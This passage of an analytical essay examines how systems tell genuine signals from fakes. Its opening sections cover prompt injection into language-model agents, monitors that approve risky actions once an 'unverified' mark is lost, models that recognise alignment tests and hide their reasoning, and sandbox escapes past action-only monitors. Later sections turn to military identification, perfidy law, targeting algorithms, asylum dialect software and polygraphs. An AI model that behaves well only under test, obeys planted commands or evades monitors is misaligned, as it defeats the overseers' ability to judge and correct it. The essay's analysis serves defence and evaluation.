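The result also held when Ye and colleagues relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's words, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Position also misled the models. The further a passage was from the start of the text, the less it registered as the developer's instructions, and inserting the developer's label made no difference. This may explain why models attend less to the later parts of long instructions.

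In 1,000 trials with planted commands, an agent obeyed 2% of the commands that registered least strongly as the user's words and 70% of those that registered most strongly. The probes therefore probably measure something that affects what the model does, although other features of the commands could account for part of the difference. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

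If the leading models work in the same way, they rely mostly on style, which outsiders can easily fake, even though they also have access to the label, which outsiders can't. Their designers would want them to rely almost entirely on the label. Their reliance on style is an understandable result of training, because the two cues almost always agree in ordinary training text, and a model that learned to use either would do equally well.

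Ye and colleagues argue that models resist known attacks mainly because they have learned to recognise them. They cite research in which models scored nearly perfectly on standard tests, but human testers who could adapt their attacks succeeded almost every time. Designers should therefore distrust a pass rate on a fixed list of attacks, just as they should distrust results from a text detector tested against only one rewriting tool. They could also use probes to check whether a new defence changes how the model represents a text's source or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

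Until models use the labels reliably, other software can enforce them. The program that fetched a web page can identify the source of the text with certainty. It can block transfers of money or files that are based on anything in the page, or ask the user to confirm them first, without relying on the model to identify the source. Users have to answer extra confirmation requests, so this makes most sense for actions that would be hard to reverse.

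### How the word "unverified" gets lost

Many agents now work in chains, in which one proposes an action, another summarises the discussion, a third stores notes and a monitor decides whether to allow the action. Each receives only what the previous one passed on, so a claim marked as unverified at the start can reach the monitor as fact, even without any deliberate deception.

Hu tested how this affects the monitor's decision, using 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. In one version, the monitor read that another agent had asserted that the action was authorised, and this claim was marked "unverified". In another, it read only that the action was authorised. The table shows how often four of the eleven monitors approved the actions.

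| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The first three monitors approved far more often without the mark, about as often as when the note said that someone had verified the claim. Part of this increase may have come from another change, since the unmarked version also left out who made the claim. The last monitor seems to have responded to the word "authorised" rather than to the warning beside it. Its approvals rose from 4% to 99% when it was told of an authorisation that nobody had checked.

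The mark often disappeared in ordinary use. Five models that wrote summaries dropped its meaning in 10% to 13% of cases, and five that compressed notes for storage dropped it in 36% to 90%. Small losses also add up, so if each step keeps the mark 90% of the time, only 59% of claims will still have it after five steps.

In a complete chain with a summariser, a memory and a monitor, approval of the risky actions rose from 0–5% with the mark intact to 57–81% without it. But with the mark intact, the three monitors also rejected 47% to 100% of safe requests, while without it they rejected none. The mark made them more suspicious of everything without making them better at distinguishing good requests from bad ones. A similar trade-off appeared when Hu told monitors not to accept unverified claims. Some followed the rule, some began to refuse legitimate requests and others went on approving.

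A more careful summariser kept the wording about verification 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Nearly all the monitors were small models, and the newest models may do better. Still, the comparison suggests that designers shouldn't rely on a summary to keep a particular sentence, or on a monitor to respond to it correctly.

Hu recommends storing a claim's status as data attached to the claim, which each step passes on unchanged. Abbas and Xu propose a similar record for identity, containing the role, who issued it, how strong the check was and when it expires. Text that a model writes should not be able to alter the issuer, the strength of the check or the expiry. An ordinary program can then block any action whose authorisation has no valid issuer. This also addresses a problem that better reading by the monitor would not solve,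 since it is as easy for an attacker to write "verified" as for a summariser to leave out "unverified".

### When a model recognises the test

People also have to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. They need to know how it will behave when it has real power and nobody is checking, but they usually judge by how it behaves in a test. An untrustworthy model that recognises the test can behave well until it ends, and may lose nothing by doing so. Its good behaviour then doesn't show how it will behave when nobody is checking.

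Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In early December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of the institute's tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

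Suppose a trustworthy model misbehaves in 0.1% of test scenarios. An untrustworthy model suspects a test in 96% of them and behaves well, but misbehaves in half of the rest, or 2% of the total. Good conduct in one scenario then has a likelihood ratio of 99.9/98, or about 1.02, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of trustworthiness. If lapses are independent, good conduct in 100 scenarios has a ratio of about 7. But if the untrustworthy model recognises all the scenarios as tests by a feature they share, such as an unusually tidy set of files, running more of them will add no evidence.

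A model can consider that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure does not show that the model was hiding anything. The risk comes from the difference between how often the model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so during real work. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, it could not use that suspicion to save misconduct for real work, and its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide.

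A model's written reasoning used to help with this problem. Models had to write out their working to solve hard tasks, so the text was partly an index of what they were doing. The institute found that models increasingly solve such tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Written reasoning is therefore turning from an index into a signal. The institute also says that no other method can yet fully replace it.

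The best reply is that tests can still reveal two things, one of which is capability. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score is hard to fake unless the model has seen the answers. In one of the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. They had been told to try, so suspecting a test gave them no reason to hold back. A low score is less reliable, since a model could fail on purpose.

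Tests can also catch careless misconduct. In the example above, a single bad act is 20 times as likely to come from the untrustworthy model as from the trustworthy one, while good acts are almost no evidence either way. A failed test should therefore count for much more than a passed one. A model that fails has also misbehaved despite having had a chance to notice the test, which is a reason to expect at least as much misconduct in real use.

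METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, weighed evidence of this kind in an October 2026 review. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

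This conclusion rests mainly on what the models can do, which is the cue that is hardest to fake in one direction, and puts little weight on how well they behaved. It will not hold for long, because each more capable model weakens it. A developer can make evidence about conduct more useful by building tests from real tasks and checking a random sample of real work, so that the model is less able to tell when its conduct counts. Checking real work requires good monitoring, and after seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

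## Telling friend from enemy in war and at borders

An air-defence crew may have a minute to judge an approaching aircraft and cannot undo a mistake, whereas a developer that is unsure about a model can test it for longer before releasing it. Armies and border agencies also face organised mimics, who can study a classifier for years and train people to beat it.

### Aircraft that don't answer

Early radar could detect an aircraft but not identify whose it was. During the Second World War, British aircraft began to carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio meant to reply automatically to friendly radar. The first sets replied to any signal of the right kind, including the enemy's. The Germans learned to trigger them and tracked British bombers by their replies. In 1944 British night fighters began doing the same to German aircraft with a device called Perfectos. German crews could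 switch their sets off, but then German gunners might shoot at them.

Military identification friend or foe (IFF) systems now send coded challenges. An aircraft needs the current key to answer, unless it relays the challenge to another aircraft that has the key, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Failure to answer is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or have an out-of-date key, and civilian aircraft don't have the key at all.

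In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile based on its flight path, and the battery got no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. A British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power.

The US Defense Science Board later counted about 4,000 flights by friendly aircraft for each enemy missile in that campaign. Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and no missile ever answers. A missile is then 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft, but there are still 40 silent friendly aircraft for every missile, so a crew that fires at everything silent will mostly kill its own side.

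IFF's defenders can fairly reply that it was meant to stop crews from firing at friends they can't see, which it does whenever the equipment works, and not to identify enemies. To decide that an aircraft that doesn't reply is hostile, a crew needs other evidence, such as its route, its radar emissions or a pilot's sighting of it.

More automation could make such decisions better or worse. In 2003 the software made the first mistake, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

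### What a white flag costs

An IFF code depends on a secret, but anyone can copy many of the protective signals used in war. Painting a red cross or waving a shirt as a white flag takes almost no effort, so the reliability of these signals depends on punishing fakers, as it does for sparrows' status badges.

The punishment comes from the law against *perfidy*. Price (2020) traces the idea to chivalric notions of honour between combatants, which lawyers first codified in the 19th century. The modern rule, Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, has three elements.

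1. Someone leads an adversary to believe that the law of war protects them, or that it obliges them to protect the adversary.
2. They intend to betray that belief.
3. They use the deception to kill, injure or capture the adversary.

Most deception in war is legal, as the table shows.

| What a fighter does | Legal position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Hides under camouflage or builds a decoy tank | Lawful ruse |
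| Raises a white flag, then shoots the soldiers who come forward | Perfidy |
| Dresses as a civilian to get close enough to kill | Perfidy |
| Paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry but attacks nobody | Misuse of the emblem, which Article 38 bans whatever the purpose |

How well the law deters false surrender depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose a war crimes conviction would hurt a commander 50 times as much as a false surrender would help. The law then deters the commander only if they think the chance of conviction is above 2%. A commander who expects to win the war, or to die in it, may put the chance lower.

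Even if no court punishes a false surrender, soldiers who have seen one will be slower to accept the next, which makes it harder for the deceiver's own side to surrender. Most of that harm falls on other people later, so it gives an army a reason to forbid perfidy and train its soldiers accordingly, but gives a desperate unit a much weaker reason to obey.

States also disagree about the rule. According to *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, Lieber Institute, 2026), Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol and dispute which harms its ban covers. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that the United States had used a secret aircraft painted to look civilian in its first boat strike, which killed eleven people in September 2025. Zagaris (2026), in *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, asks whether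 this was perfidy. Officials of a powerful state may reasonably doubt that they will ever have to answer that question in court.

### Whether software can recognise surrender

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that these weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or fighters from people who are surrendering, because this takes human judgment of subtle cues and intentions.

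Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law does not require anyone to infer unexpressed intentions. The protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier must make that intention clear. The recognised ways of surrendering include laying down arms and raising both hands. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and that some weapons already do.

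Putting down a rifle and raising both hands is also harder to exploit than a flag. Someone who has done this can no longer shoot, so a person faking surrender gives up most of the benefit of the trick, while a person who means it loses nothing they wanted to keep. The faker may still have a hidden bomb or friends waiting nearby, but these gestures are better evidence than a flag alone, which is a reason to train software to look for them too.

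Wounded soldiers are a harder case, because an unconscious soldier can't signal anything. The law protects those whom an attacker should recognise as unable to defend themselves. Wood points out that this depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman in a trench can see who is wounded but the pilot of a fast jet can't, so the pilot's legal duty is less demanding. Applied to machines, this standard could give armies a reason to use drones with poor cameras. Wood answers that commanders must also take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, so an army may lawfully use a drone with poor sensors in fewer places.

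Civilian status is even harder to judge when fighters wear no uniform. The protocol requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, and civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Wood therefore suggests that a machine, like a soldier, should often wait until someone uses a weapon. The machine would then rely on a cue to conduct instead of identity, and this cue is close to an index because a gunman can't attack without showing it. A machine can also wait longer than a soldier can, since the first shot may destroy only the machine. But people who act as lookouts, carry supplies or telephone targets to a mortar crew also take part, and software will miss many of them. Wood accepts that a cautious system would treat them as civilians.

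In one of Wood's examples, a command centre has soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would shoot the soldiers and three to five civilians whose mops and telephone receivers it mistakes for rifles and pistols. Wood argues that if the law permits the bomb, it requires the commander to use the drone instead, because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

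The comparison seems right for a single attack in which the drone's errors are known, but it is less reliable once the enemy has studied the drone. Soldiers who learn that it looks for uniforms and rifles can change their clothes and hide their weapons. The drone will then fail to identify more of them, and the army that owns it will want to loosen its criteria. With looser criteria, the drone would shoot more civilians, so an error rate measured before the enemy adapted would not justify continuing to use it.

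### Deceiving an algorithm

White and colleagues describe a convoy of unmanned vehicles that approaches an enemy position at dusk. It sends recognised humanitarian codes, moves as a medical evacuation would and has digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The defenders' software classifies it as medical and holds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. No human saw a false flag, so it is unclear whether this is perfidy.

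Deceiving a machine into holding fire may not be perfidy on a strict reading of Article 37, which refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading him to "believe" something, because software does not trust or believe. This reading has some merit. Jamming a radar or hiding from a heat-seeking camera is legal, and *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* treats countermeasures against military AI as generally lawful ruses too. If every input that made a machine hold fire counted as perfidy, ordinary camouflage might become a war crime.

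White and colleagues prefer a functional reading, in which a machine counts as relying on a signal if the signal makes it hold fire as the law requires. They base this on what they call a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully an army programs its weapons to respect medical signals, the more it exposes itself to an enemy who fakes them. If faking these signals were legal, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore them, and real ambulances would lose protection.

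The functional reading seems better for the convoy, because people chose to let the software apply the law for them and relied on the signals through it. This reading need not outlaw camouflage either, since using a decoy does not involve claiming legal protection.

The hard cases involve adversarial perturbation. An attacker might broadcast noise that sounds random but makes the enemy's classifier identify a medical convoy. A human listener would hear no protective signal, so this looks more like electronic warfare than the use of a false red cross. White and colleagues would still call it perfidy if the attacker designed the noise to gain legal protection and then exploited that protection. Proving this may require access to the system and its design records, because a state can say that its software produced the signal without anyone intending it.

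Software could learn such a trick on its own. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, Lieber Institute, 2025) considers an AI agent that defends a military network and learns by trial and error. Such agents can already set up decoys that make a system look like something else. Suppose the network suffers 100 attacks a week under its own name and would suffer 20 if it posed as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If the agent's only goal is to reduce successful attacks, posing as the ICRC would serve that goal.

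The example is hypothetical. If it did happen, Kwik and Wiese think the operators would probably violate the ban on misusing the emblem even if they hadn't foreseen the misuse, because the ban doesn't depend on intent. Posing as an ordinary civilian network purely for defence seems to be legal. Kwik and Wiese recommend training agents under human supervision never to imitate certain names, signs and addresses. A fixed block outside the agent would be safer, since an agent can't learn to bypass a rule that other software enforces.

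### Emblems that a computer can check

The other remedy is to make the emblem hard to fake. The ICRC is developing an Authenticated Digital Emblem, or ADEM, for the computers of hospitals and aid organisations. An authority such as a government issues a credential certifying that a particular system is entitled to protection. The emblem is designed to let attackers check it without revealing that they are doing so, because few armies would use a check that warned the target.

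Faking an emblem would then require a stolen key or a dishonest issuer instead of a copied image. Kwik and Wiese think a defensive AI agent would be extremely unlikely to forge one. By December 2025, ADEM had been tested at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. But it is still a proposal, and the protocol's list of recognised signals does not yet include it.

Even with a valid signature, the digital emblem proves only that an authority approved a system, which may since have been used for an attack. The emblem also helps only against attackers who want to obey the law. Criminals who extort money from hospitals could use it to find more of them, so an organisation may sensibly decide not to display it. During any transition, many real hospitals will have no digital emblem, so attackers must not treat its absence as permission to attack.

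Vehicles could carry something similar. The protocol already provides for medical aircraft to identify themselves by radar transponder, but anyone with a transponder can send an ordinary code. Requiring a signed answer to a fresh challenge would have exposed the false convoy unless the people in it had obtained a key.

### Target lists from phone records

Fighters who hide among civilians display no emblem, so some armies look for them in records of calls, contacts and movements. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a program that the US National Security Agency tried out on the records of 55 million phones in Pakistan. It was meant to find al-Qaeda couriers by scoring people on their travel and on habits such as swapping SIM cards or receiving calls but never making them.

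According to the slides, the program wrongly flagged 0.18% of people at a setting that found half of the known couriers. A refined version wrongly flagged 0.008%. Even rates this low produce many false alarms in a population of 55 million, of whom the table assumes 1,000 were couriers.

| | First version | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | about 99,000 | about 4,400 |
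| Share of flagged people who are couriers | 0.5% | 10% |

The agency had only seven known couriers for training and testing, so the claim that it found half of them is very uncertain. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, who travelled to interview militants for his job. Journalists and couriers can have nearly the same travel and contacts, so these cues can't separate them. The slides don't show that anyone ordered a strike based on a score alone.

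In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names had found it correct about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

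The 90% figure, if accurate, is the share of marked people who were militants. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed, and it would fall if commanders lowered the score needed to get on the list. It could also fall as the war changed how civilians behaved. Changing phones and addresses reportedly counted as suspicious, and people who flee bombing do both.

Fighters also adapt. A former American drone operator told The Intercept in 2014 that some Taliban members put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mixed them up and each left with a different one. Others lent their phones to friends or relatives. The person now carrying the phone may die as a result, whereas a mimic who fooled the filter in the spam example harmed only the filter's users.

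The best argument for these systems is that the cues they use are hard to give up. A fighter can change clothes in a minute, but one who stops using phones to evade detection has to send messengers and can't coordinate quickly. The lists can also direct analysts towards people they would otherwise miss. These are strong reasons to use a score to decide whom to investigate, but poor reasons to use one to decide whom to kill, because a false alarm can be corrected during an investigation but not after a strike.

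### Dialect software and asylum claims

Germany makes a similar inference at its borders, with lower but still serious stakes. A Syrian may qualify for protection where a Moroccan would not, and many applicants have no passport. In 2017 the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced software called DIAS to identify applicants' dialects. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links its introduction partly to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had won protection by posing as a Syrian. His hearing was in French, and asking him to speak Arabic might have exposed him without software.

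The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains that DIAS compares the sounds and sentence structure of this speech with its language models and reports probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. Officials see the result before they ask where the applicant is from.

The fullest figures are in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question in August 2022. In tests, the dialect recognition software DIAS correctly recognised about 85% of Arabic samples, 78% of Pashto samples and 73% of Dari and Farsi samples. Officials used it 15,052 times in 2021. That year, 22.5% of the reports on first-time applicants without a passport did not support the applicant's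 account.

The software's own errors could account for most of the 22.5% of applicants it contradicted, so the share who lied could be much lower. Suppose DIAS wrongly contradicts 15% of truthful applicants and correctly contradicts 85% of untruthful ones. The 22.5% total would then mean that about 11% of applicants misstated their origin, and that about 60% of those contradicted told the truth.

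The real figures could be better or worse, because they depend on who lies and how. DIAS sorts Arabic into five broad groups, one of which, Levantine, covers Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. A Lebanese applicant who claims to be Syrian will therefore usually match, so the report is almost useless against that lie. It should do much better against a Moroccan who makes the same claim. A truthful Syrian from near the Iraqi border may speak a dialect closer to Iraqi. Verfassungsblog adds that minority dialects and years spent in other countries can also mislead the software.

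The results for small groups vary widely. Reports failed to support the claimed origin of 9% of Yemeni applicants in 2021 and 72% in the first half of 2022. The applicants may have changed, the software may have changed, since BAMF retrained its Arabic models in 2021, or there may have been very few cases. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing where these people came from.

AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* quotes Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, as saying that it is "probably pretty much hopeless" to draw sharp lines between spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto. Liberman does not specialize in these languages, and Farsi and Dari are much closer to each other than either is to Pashto. BAMF added all three to the software in July 2022 but stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023 to speed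 up their cases.

Applicants can also try to fake a dialect. BAMF (2022) refused to release its assessment of the system's risks, partly because applicants could practise the features of sound and syntax that the software looks for. That is a reasonable ground for keeping some details secret, but BAMF is also conceding that the cue can be faked. Accent conversion software is hard to use in front of an official, but a fake dialect is easier to keep up in a rehearsed description of a picture than in an hour of conversation. BAMF could pay Arabic speakers from other regions to try faking a dialect, and publish their success rate without publishing the features.

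An outside evaluation would also help. BAMF once expected results in 2018, but in 2022 it was still planning the evaluation. A university in Nuremberg carried out an evaluation in 2024, but according to Verfassungsblog the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

The government defends DIAS as offering only a hint. In its answer of 20 November, *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it maintains that results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin, but help officials ask better questions. If officials use the results this way, a truthful applicant who gets a false mismatch faces a harder interview, and officials can order a separate report from a language expert if doubts remain. A match can also help someone who fled without papers, and more than three quarters of reports supported the applicant.

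This is a good defence if officials treat the result as a hint. Verfassungsblog doubts that they do, because dialect is often the only other evidence of origin and staff get little training in the software's limits. BAMF can't say exactly how much weight the reports carry in decisions. It could find out by withholding the report in a random sample of cases until the official had recorded a first judgment, then counting how often officials changed that judgment after reading the report.

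### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same problem is worse for the polygraph, or lie detector, because the people governments use it to find are extremely rare. The machine records responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. An innocent person who fears failing may respond much as a liar does, so these responses are a poor sign of lying.

The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results if a hypothetical agency gave polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, which was higher than the evidence justified for this kind of screening.

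| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

At the first setting, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy. At the second, it classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. Passing the test at the second setting also only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1% to 0.08%.

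The calculation assumes that the spies don't try to beat the test. People can use mental or physical effort to alter all the responses that a polygraph measures, and the National Research Council found that some of these countermeasures seem to work in the laboratory. Spies have the most reason to learn them, and a foreign agency can teach them. If training let half of the eight spies who would otherwise fail at the first setting pass, the testing agency would catch four and still suspect 1,598 loyal employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

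Supporters of the polygraph have a better argument in its effect on people who believe it works than in its accuracy. Those people may decide not to spy, not to apply for the job, or to confess during the interview. The National Research Council thought these benefits were probably real but noted that they come from belief in the test, not from its validity. They are therefore fragile, since a spy whose trainers know the research will not share the belief. Managers who do share it may relax other precautions.

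A doctor who gets a positive result from a rough screening test can usually order a more accurate one. The National Research Council found no comparable follow-up test for a failed polygraph, and advised that failing should at most lead to a detailed investigation and never be the only grounds for dismissal.

An agency can also raise the base rate by testing fewer people. The US Department of Energy cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If ten spies all held posts among the 2,500 most sensitive, the smaller programme would still catch eight of them at the first setting. The number of loyal employees who failed would fall from about 3,200 to 400, which is still 50 for every spy caught.
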